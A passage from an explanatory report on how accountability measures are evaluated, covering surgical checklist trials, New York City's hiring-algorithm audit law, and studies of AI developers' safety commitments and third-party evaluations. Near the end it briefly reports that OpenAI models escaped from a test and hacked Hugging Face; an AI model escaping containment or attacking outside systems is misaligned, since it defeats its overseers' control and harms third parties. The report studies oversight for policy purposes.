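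| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues | Haugen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Eight, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario | Two, in Norway |
| Design | Before and after | Before and after | Random order of introduction |
| Operations without checklist | 3,733 | 109,341 | 2,212 |
| Operations with checklist | 3,955 | 106,370 | 2,263 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant | 1.6% to 1.0%, not significant |
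| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82%, not significant | 19.9% to 11.5% |

One explanation is that the first study overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, and staff knew that researchers were watching. The fall in deaths was based on small numbers, roughly 56 before the checklist and 32 after. Practice also seems to have changed less than the death rate. Teams carried out all six tracked safety steps in 34 percent of operations before the checklist and 57 percent after it. That increase alone seems unlikely to have prevented almost half of all deaths.

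The other explanation is that staff at many Ontario hospitals filled in the checklist without really doing the checks. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and prominent patient-safety researcher, argued in an editorial published with the study that this was the likely reason for the disappointing result. The province made hospitals report publicly how often they used the checklist, and they reported almost universal use, but a nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is washing his hands. The hospitals in the first study had introduced the checklist with training and the support of local leaders.

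The Norwegian trial gives some support to each side. It had a stronger design than the other two studies, and complications fell by more than 40%, so a weak design can't explain all of the benefit that Haynes and colleagues found. But the trial covered only two hospitals, where researchers introduced the checklist carefully, so it doesn't show what happens when a government orders a hundred hospitals to comply.

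The Ontario result also leaves room for a modest benefit. After adjusting for differences between patients, Urbach and colleagues estimated that the odds of death fell by 9 percent, with a confidence interval from a 20 percent fall to a 3 percent rise. This rules out a halving of deaths in Ontario, where surgery was already safer than in the average hospital of the first study. It does not rule out a smaller effect that would still be worth having. If the fall from 0.71 to 0.65 percent was real, it amounted to about 64 deaths avoided among the operations in the second period:

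106,370 × (0.0071 − 0.0065) ≈ 64

Both explanations make it hard to judge an AI checklist by its first pilot. If early before-and-after studies exaggerate benefits, a promising result from one enthusiastic company needs a comparison group before a government acts on it. If implementation is the problem, the company's result may be correct but a poor guide to what a legal requirement would achieve elsewhere. The data scientists who filled in impact assessments afterwards to satisfy clients behaved much as Leape thought Ontario's surgical teams had.

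The two explanations call for different remedies, however. If a checklist fails because it asks the wrong questions, the company should rewrite it. If it fails because staff only pretend to use it, the company should change who is responsible for it and how much time they get. The company's own completion rate could be close to 100 percent in both cases, so an evaluator can tell them apart only by observing how teams use the checklist as well as counting results.

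AI checklists are also less specific than surgical ones, and their effects are harder to measure. Confirming which knee to operate on can prevent a particular error, whereas an AI team can tick "we have considered fairness" without having done anything in particular. Ontario's researchers could also use routine records of deaths within 30 days of an operation, while AI companies usually lack comparable records of harm.

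## What studies of New York City's hiring algorithm law found

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, creates some of the records AI evaluators usually lack. It requires employers that rely on certain hiring software to publish figures on how the software treats applicants of different sexes and races. Two groups of researchers and the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, have since examined how the law is working. Their studies mostly check compliance, and they show how a law's wording can limit what anyone learns about its effects.

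### Three duties and no pass mark

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) calls the software "automated employment decision tools". According to a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on the employer's website, and tell applicants in the city that the tool will assess them. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

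The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance:

(40 / 100) / (50 / 100) = 0.8

Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection process disadvantages a group. It is a rule of thumb and doesn't settle whether an employer has broken the law. Local Law 144 doesn't use the rule, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating that law, although it might be violating other laws against discrimination.

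Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, but few employers interview exactly half of the people who apply. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer then interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

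The law applies only if a tool replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of a tool meets this test. Suppose two companies use the same scoring software and give its score 40 percent of the weight in their decisions. The law applies to the company that splits the other 60 percent equally between an interview and a writing test, because the score outweighs each of them. It does not apply to the company that gives the whole 60 percent to the interview, which then outweighs the score.

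### A search of 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested whether job seekers could find the audits and notices. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students trained by the researchers spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers checked what the students found and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

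| | Employers | With an audit report | With a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The sample came mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The researchers also drew the sample from a list that included employers from their pilot study. They knew some of these employers had published audits, so including them probably raised the rate. But the students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

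Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can conclude that about 95 percent of these employers were breaking the law. An employer with no visible audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the law. It might have sent its notice by email or posted its audit where the students didn't look. It might also be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have received a bad audit and kept it private. Some of these would be violations and others would not, and an outsider can't tell them apart.

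The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can't read missing evidence of compliance as a violation. The public doesn't know how many of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers. If 20 did, 18 audits would mean that 90 percent had published one, but if 200 did, the figure would be 9 percent.

Twenty-six employers completed the researchers' questionnaire, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. Nobody outside the companies could check whether this was true.

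One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. This is a change in practice, but the only evidence is the company's own account. The change doesn't show that the company's applicants were treated more fairly, because the law doesn't require audits of the human recruiters who decide instead. Those recruiters could be more or less biased than the software.

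The law is also supposed to let applicants read audits and avoid employers with biased tools. The students often failed to find a notice or an audit, after clicking through an average of 17 pages for a notice and 19 for an audit. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the 13 distinct audit reports they collected explained enough for a job seeker to make an informed choice. Employers also don't have to offer a human review unless another law requires one, for example because of a disability, so an applicant who found and understood a worrying audit might have no alternative but to apply elsewhere.

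### Reasons to withhold a bad audit

The audits that employers did publish showed few signs of bias. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but employers also had a strong reason to publish only good results.

A low ratio can attract a federal investigation or a lawsuit, and no federal agency has promised to spare employers who disclose one under a local law. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for non-compliance at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and point out that a federal case could cost much more. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to break the city's law quietly rather than disclose a low ratio.

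There is some evidence that this happens. In a companion study by Groves and colleagues, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. Some people in the auditing industry also believed that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.8 in two areas. The employer didn't answer their enquiry and may simply have stopped using the tool.

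Selective publication could easily produce figures like these. If half of all audits were bad, and employers published 90 percent of the good ones and 2 percent of the bad ones, about 98 percent of published audits would be good. These rates are hypothetical and the true ones are unknown, but published audits can't be treated as a fair sample of the tools in use.

### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 for every audit published under the law. The work took six researchers hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central list and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job.

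The researchers found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98 percent of these companies use software to manage job applications. The two figures are not directly comparable, because much of that software may fall outside the law. This is also a case of null compliance, since a missing audit does not show that a company broke the law.

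In this larger collection, 53 percent of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. That seems to contradict the nine low ratios out of 386, but the first figure counts audits and the second counts individual ratios. The 13 reports in the earlier study had about 30 ratios each. If each ratio independently had the same small chance of being low, the share of reports with at least one low ratio would be:

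1 − (1 − 9/386)³⁰ ≈ 51 percent

Ratios within a report are not really independent, so this shows only that the two findings can both be true. A single low ratio is weak evidence of bias, because an audit that compares many groups, some of them small, will often produce one by chance.

Other problems made the audits hard to trust even where employers had complied:

- **Test data.** The law allows auditors to use test data if a tool has too little real data for a statistically significant audit. About 16 percent of reports did so. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores will tend to look fair, whatever the tool does with real people.
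- **Pooled data.** Auditors may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. A company can therefore post an audit based on little or none of its own hiring, even if it sets a much higher cut-off score than the others.
- **Small groups.** Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. This often removed Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

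Some employers and auditors did not follow the rules. The law requires employers to disclose when they first used a tool, but the researchers could not find the date in 86 percent of audits. In 54 percent of audits, they also found ratios above 1, which should be impossible if auditors compare every group with the most selected one.

Even so, some companies presented their audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit did not appear to state how many applicants were in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though it lacked demographic data for most of the applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

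### How missing data can change a ratio

Applicants often decline to state their sex or race. Auditors leave these people out of the ratios and report how many there were. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants were missing from the calculation, and in several they far outnumbered those included.

The table adds 50 applicants of unrecorded sex to the earlier example and assumes the tool rejected all of them. It shows how the result depends on their actual sex.

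| The 50 rejected applicants | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in an audit | 50/100 = 0.50 | 40/100 = 0.40 | 0.80 |
| All women | 50/100 = 0.50 | 40/150 = 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 25 men and 25 women | 50/125 = 0.40 | 40/125 = 0.32 | 0.80 |
| All men | 50/150 = 0.33 | 40/100 = 0.40 | 0.83, with men behind |

The published figure would be 0.8 in every case, so a tool that appears to just meet the four-fifths rule might actually fall far short of it or favour women.

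Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the real audits. For each group in turn, they assumed that all the missing applicants belonged to it, then calculated its selection rate if the tool had rejected all of them and if it had selected all of them, keeping the other groups' rates as published. Where the audits gave enough information, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

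The true share of ratios that low may be below 70 percent, because the calculation assumes the worst case both times, that every missing applicant belonged to one group and that the tool rejected them all. When the researchers instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, the figure fell to 28 percent, which still assumes the worst case for how many advanced.

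Part of this uncertainty is avoidable, because an employer knows whether its tool selected an applicant even when it does not know the applicant's sex. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits include the selection rate for applicants whose demographic details are missing, which would narrow the limits considerably.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and judged the agency's enforcement system ineffective. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes the audit's methods and the agency's reply. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which produced a fifth of the bias audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so they have an interest in how strictly the city reviews such work.

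DCWP had reviewed 32 companies that the Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had identified as publishing audits. It found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. These involved the quality and data of the audits, the independence of the auditors, and public posting. According to DLA Piper, DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

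The gap between one and 17 is good evidence that DCWP's reviews missed possible violations, but it doesn't show how many employers break the law. Nobody has confirmed the 17, and one company could account for several. All 32 companies had published something, and the comparison leaves out employers that posted no audit, where the most serious violations may be.

The Comptroller's staff also tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's information line, with questions about hiring tools. This resembles a planted-fault test, since the callers knew where each complaint should have gone. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. In one call, the operator told the caller to complain to the employer the complaint was about.

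DCWP relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about automated hiring tools, Hoodline (2026) reports. Lost calls can explain only part of this. If real callers got through as often as the test callers did, two complaints would imply about eight attempts, still very few for a city with millions of workers. A more likely reason is that applicants seldom know that a tool has assessed them or whether the law covers it.

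In June 2025 testimony on a City Council bill, DCWP had also mentioned the small number of complaints and promised to continue an "education-first" approach. It told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to depend on complaints. But a lack of complaints no more proves that employers are obeying the law than a missing audit proves a violation, especially when most test calls were misdirected.

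The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to record complaints properly, train staff, monitor the yearly audit requirement and ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate all of the potential violations. These refusals are important despite their small number, because better handling of complaints will achieve little if hardly anyone complains.

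### Changes during 2026

The city's stated approach became tougher in 2026. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, came to DCWP from the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani increased the agency's budget and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, also describes a new research and analytics division and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Levine has emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, which covers a City Council hearing on AI in October.

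In May, council members proposed an office of AI oversight within DCWP that would run an online complaints portal, inform the public and recommend enforcement action. The portal would address the lost calls, but it would still depend on applicants noticing that something was wrong.

The Comptroller also reported on the city's own use of AI. City & State (2026) describes a similar weakness there, because the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city's technology office replied that its latest yearly list contained a record number of tools. As with incident reports, a longer list may only mean that agencies reported more of the tools they use.

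The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) may be the most relevant change for evaluation. It orders a study and a public report on how automated employment decision tools and other algorithmic tools affect employees. The study's value for judging Local Law 144 will depend on whether it includes applicants, because the earlier law was mainly meant to protect people whom a tool rejects, and they never become employees.

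### Whether hiring became fairer

Wright and colleagues argue that the law should ultimately be judged by whether it reduces discrimination where employers use automated tools, and conclude that null compliance prevents anyone from knowing whether it does. That is true of the public record, but employers hold far better data than they publish, and the city could require them to provide it.

The published ratios are not a reliable way to track change over time. Of the 25 reports from 2023 that Gerchick and colleagues found, only 13 had a successor in 2024, and some successors seemed to use data from the same period as before. The average ratio could also rise just because employers with bad results stopped publishing.

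A better study would collect selection rates by sex and race at every stage up to the job offer, before and after July 2023. It would then compare the change in those rates with the change for comparable jobs outside the city, a difference-in-differences design. A bank with branches in New York and Chicago could supply both sets of records, but the mix of qualifications among its applicants might have changed differently in the two cities.

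Researchers could avoid the problem of qualifications by sending employers invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Bertrand and Mullainathan used this method in a well-known 2004 experiment and found that applicants with white-sounding names got about 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. To evaluate a law, researchers would have to measure the gap in two places and two periods, which makes eight groups of applications. Suppose about 8 percent of applications get a callback and a law narrows the gap by 1.5 percentage points. With the same error rates as in the earlier calculations, each group would need:

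7.84 × 8 × (0.08 × 0.92) / 0.015² ≈ 20,500 applications

That is about 164,000 applications in all. It is too late to collect the first half for Local Law 144, but researchers could still use the design to test stricter enforcement or a similar law elsewhere. They would need fewer applications if they sent them only to employers whose tools the law covers, since the effect there should be larger, but they currently have no way to identify those employers. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, which would give researchers the list.

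## What checks of AI developers' safety commitments found

Frontier AI developers have made many public promises about safety, some to governments and some in their own policies. There are few enough developers that researchers can check the promises one by one, but most of the evidence needed to tell whether a company kept them is internal. Outsiders have therefore relied mainly on what companies publish.

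### Eight promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour before release (known as red-teaming), to report what the models can and cannot do, and to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model. The White House created no mechanism for monitoring whether companies kept these commitments.

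Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They then looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies met each indicator, which required 480 judgements. They accepted only documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024, and used an AI search service to supplement their own search.

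Much of the wording was too vague to judge directly, so the researchers also had to decide what evidence would be enough. The results depended heavily on these decisions, as four of the indicators show.

| Indicator | Evidence that earned the point | Companies with the point |
|---|---|---|
| Empower trust and safety teams | A named team with documented resources or authority | 2 of 16 |
| Share information with government | An agreement giving the US AI Safety Institute access to models | 2 of 16 |
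| Cover the named risks in red-teaming | Exercises on every risk area in the commitment | 2 of 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | Membership of the institute's consortium | 16 of 16 |

OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 percent (25 of the 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, with 13.3 percent. The average was just over half. The final version of the paper reports it as 54 percent in the abstract and 53.3 percent in the results, but the individual company scores it lists average 52.5 percent.

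The paper also gives two averages for model weight security, 17 percent and 22.9 percent. The details support the lower one. Eleven companies got none of the three points, and the three best got two each. The remaining two companies scored lower than the best three, so they can have had only one point each:

(3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (16 × 3) = 8/48 ≈ 17 percent

### What silence does to a score

Wang and colleagues gave a company no point when they found too little public evidence, because they had no access to internal records and giving credit without evidence would have rewarded secrecy. But only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven without telling the public.

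A company that did 24 of the 30 things it promised but documented only 15 would score 50 percent, the same as a company that did only 15 and documented them all. This problem is worst for weight security, because describing defences in detail could help an attacker. The 17 percent is good evidence that companies disclose little about how they protect weights, but weak evidence that they protect them badly. Wang and colleagues accept that full disclosure would be unwise, but point out that at least one company met each indicator, so the others could probably disclose more.

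The scores can't be read as a minimum either, because companies got some points too easily. Many received full marks for watermarking AI-generated images and audio because they made no models that produce any. These indicators account for four of the 30 points. A company that scored 11 out of 30 with those four points would have scored 7 out of 26 without the indicators, or 27 percent instead of 37. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even if a company did something else that undermined them. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

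Two of the researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements (75.6 percent). The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people answering yes-or-no questions will often agree by luck. If both had awarded points at random 53 percent of the time, they would have agreed on about half:

0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50

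Cohen's kappa, which uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for this:

(0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.51

That is moderate agreement by the usual conventions. Different scorers would still rank OpenAI above Apple, but they might reorder companies with similar scores in the middle of the table.

Even a perfect score would not show that the commitments changed anything. The automated search covered what companies had done since the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first of them signed, so a company could earn points for practices it had before signing. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it has a commercial reason to do. The researchers scored no companies that had declined to sign, so they had no comparison group. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, compared with 44.6 percent for the eight that signed that September.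 Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies making such promises in future report what they did for each one, and whether they would have done it anyway.

A year after the first signings, *MIT Technology Review* asked the original seven companies what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the resulting article found evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing and public reporting.

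### What companies did about bad test results

A promise to let outsiders test a model achieves little if the company ignores the results. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Casper, Singh and colleagues looked for signs that companies had acted on such results. (Casper also co-wrote the defence of early, "evidence-seeking" regulation.) The team collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and specialist organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 separate findings.

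Most of these findings didn't call for a response from a particular company. The researchers classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. They then searched for a public response to each one. A response counted only if it was a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company explicitly attributed to the finding.

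They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86.0 percent). The other 25 are unusually informative because a response counted only if the company credited the outside evaluation with the fix, and in doing so the company gave its reason for acting. This is closer to evidence of a change in practice than anything in the White House study.

But the same requirement makes every unattributed fix invisible. A company might fix a flaw quietly because its lawyers prefer not to admit the problem, or because its own staff had already found it. The share of findings that companies really acted on therefore depends on how often they give credit:

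true response rate = visible response rate / share of fixes that companies attribute

Companies visibly responded to 14 percent of serious warnings. The true rate would be 28 percent if they attributed half of their fixes to the warnings, and 56 percent if they attributed a quarter, but nobody outside the companies knows what share they attribute. Casper and colleagues therefore conclude only that public evidence of consistent, verifiable responses is limited. Their data do not show that companies ignore the other 86 percent.

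Timing may also matter, because the study appeared in November 2026 and companies had at most a few months to respond to the latest findings. Evaluators could avoid the attribution problem by repeating their tests on each company's next model. If an attack that used to work now failed, they would know that something had changed, though the company might have blocked only that attack without fixing the underlying weakness.

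Governments did little more with the findings. Casper and colleagues documented some policy use for 40 of the 211, and only one case involved binding action. They recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and checking that problems are fixed, modelled on the oversight of industries such as food, drugs and finance.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, published in May 2026, called independent evaluations critical to the safety ecosystem and recommended ways to design them so that they assess models validly. Better-designed tests would give a company less reason to dismiss a bad result, but they would not oblige it to act on one.

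Developers also conduct most of the evaluations they cite. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that 68 percent of the 519 evaluations it traced in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models, were internal. In some cases, developers helped fund the outside organisations that evaluated their models, a conflict of interest that certification bodies share. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), system cards often contain little detail about outside evaluators' methods. This makes it harder to tell whether a finding warranted a response.

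### Whether being scored changes disclosure

Publishing scores might itself push companies to improve. The best evidence on this comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has rated developers on 100 disclosure indicators since 2023. The indicators include the sources of training data, the energy used in training and the number of people who use a model. The latest edition is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). Two of its authors, Klyman and Bommasani, also worked on the White House study, much of whose method came from the index.

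| Edition | Average score out of 100 | Companies | How the team got its information |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 10 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 58 | 14 | Reports from all 14 companies |
| December 2025 | 40.7 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, and the team's own search for six |

The rise in 2024 is fairly good evidence that scoring can increase disclosure. The indicators were the same as in 2023, and companies released new information on an average of 16.6 of them in reports they prepared for the index. They probably would not have released the same details at that time without it. The gains were uneven among developers in both editions, with AI21 Labs gaining 50 points and OpenAI gaining one.

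The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The team replaced the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), raised the bar for several of them. It also scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last place with 14 points. Adding new companies doesn't explain why Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, but the stricter indicators might partly explain those drops.

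Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used in training, and the resulting carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these, which a change in scoring can't explain.

Lower participation probably explains part of the fall as well. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher than those that left the team to search for information, and the share that wrote one dropped from all of them to about half. A good score may therefore partly reflect a company's willingness to write a report. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 table. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see little benefit in a high one.

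There are too few developers to run a good trial by randomly choosing which ones to score, but the index's team could randomize the indicators instead. It could announce a random half of its new indicators a year in advance, keep the rest secret, and then score companies on all of them. If disclosure rose more on the announced half, the index would have caused the difference. The trial would still measure only disclosure, and a company can publish its energy use without reducing it.

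### Grading the promises themselves

A company can keep all its safety commitments if it commits to very little, so some researchers grade the content of safety policies. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, 12 companies published frameworks describing how they would manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored these frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They took the criteria from an earlier proposal by Campos and others that adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Campos was also one of the graders.

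One criterion asks whether a company states the greatest risk it will accept, for instance as a number of deaths. A framework gets 0 percent if it omits the subject, 25 percent if it partially addresses it, and up to 100 percent for an exemplary answer. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by how important they judged each one, then gave equal weight to four broad areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

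Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Matching the best of the 12 companies on every criterion would have earned only 54 percent. Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational, so a score of 20 percent shows how far a document is from their ideal, not what share of its risks the company manages. They also checked whether companies had made commitments, not how good those commitments were, so a company could earn points for setting a danger threshold that was far too high.

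SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24 percent. The graders disclose this and publish a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 judgements, so readers can check whether they were generous. But one researcher proposed each score and others reviewed it, so the graders did not score independently and their rate of agreement can't be calculated.

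The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, relies more on expert opinion. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. Each expert graded the areas that suited their expertise and could weight the evidence as they liked. The institute averaged the letter grades and kept individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how far the experts agreed.

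The two gradings can be compared for the five companies that appear in both. The table adds the White House scores for contrast.

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Safety framework (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ |
| Google (DeepMind for frameworks) | 77% | 20% | C |
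| Meta | 67% | 21% | C− |
| xAI | Not scored | 16% | D |

The graders ranked the companies in almost the same order, differing only over Google DeepMind and Meta. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. Graders who use other criteria can disagree more. AI Lab Watch, a separate project that also considers factors such as safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, whereas Stelling and colleagues scored them one point apart.

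Scores depend mostly on the benchmark, so either of OpenAI's two scores could mislead a reader who saw it alone. OpenAI got 83 percent when researchers looked for any public evidence that it had met fairly loose promises, and 33 percent when they compared its written policy with practice in the nuclear industry.

Some of the institute's indicators also reflect its own priorities. One records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement that called for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A reader who opposes that prohibition could reasonably discount this indicator. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, and the institute published their replies in full but acknowledges that it can't verify them.

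Gradings can still reveal weakened commitments that a check of promise-keeping will miss. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some of them made pausing depend on what competitors do. A company that has withdrawn a pledge can no longer break it, so its record of keeping promises could improve even as its policy weakens. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why.

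The Future of Life Institute's grades give little sign that grading improves safety. Anthropic had the highest grade, a C+, in the *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), and led with the same grade a year later. The two grades are hard to compare because the expert panel and the indicators changed, and the experts may also expect more of companies as models become more capable.

### Promises with legal force

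California's SB 53 has turned some of these promises into legal duties. Its main requirements took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it.

This makes a company's silence much easier to interpret than it was in the White House study. If a company promised in its framework to publish a risk assessment, the absence of that document is enough to show that it broke the promise. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in September of releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. The accusation is not a legal finding, and Stelling and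 colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

A researcher checking compliance also has to read the right document. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, but Stelling and colleagues graded its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive, so their grade doesn't measure how well Anthropic complies with SB 53. Anthropic has argued that the law should explicitly forbid developers from lying about compliance with their frameworks.

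Full compliance with SB 53 would not have ruled out one of the year's most serious incidents. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, an incident the law did not cover. In August, after the hack, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request provides little evidence about whether SB 53 had changed the company's safety work before the incident.

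Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. No study seems to have scored signatories on whether they follow the code. One reason may be that signatories give their safety frameworks to the regulator, the EU's AI Office, which can then see evidence that outside researchers can't. Wan and colleagues found that signatories were slightly more transparent than other developers, mainly about matters such as usage policies. But the code was only months old, and the companies that signed it may already have been more open.

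*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined how people who share models on Hugging Face refer to the Act, using 1,394 cards that mention it. In 1,128 (81 percent), the publisher wrote only a short statement about compliance or responsibility, typically naming who must comply without explaining how. The researchers searched only English text and note that a publisher can document compliance without naming the Act. Like the missing audits in New York, these figures are not a count of violations.

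### Evidence from inside the companies

An assessor working inside a company could resolve some of the uncertainty about what the company hasn't disclosed. Internal records might show whether engineers had quietly fixed a flaw or ignored it, and whether a company that publishes nothing about how it secures its model weights has good defences. Leading developers have committed to giving outsiders this kind of access, according to *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), a Brookings commentary on how to make the results of such assessments useful.

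*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an early case in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave non-public information to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and let it publish its Frontier Risk Report without their approval. METR removed some supporting context and did not mark every omission, so readers had to take part of the report on trust. The paper recommends that assessors publish detailed reports at least every three months. It also warns against letting developers block unfavourable findings, even though that power might persuade more of them to take part.

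Better access would make these checks more accurate, but they would still measure what developers disclose and how they respond to findings, and risk can rise even when both improve. A developer could run every test it promised, address every finding and then release a model so much more capable that the overall risk increased. Showing that a commitment had reduced risk would require evidence of what would have happened without it. The best such evidence would probably be records of launches that the company's framework delayed or changed.
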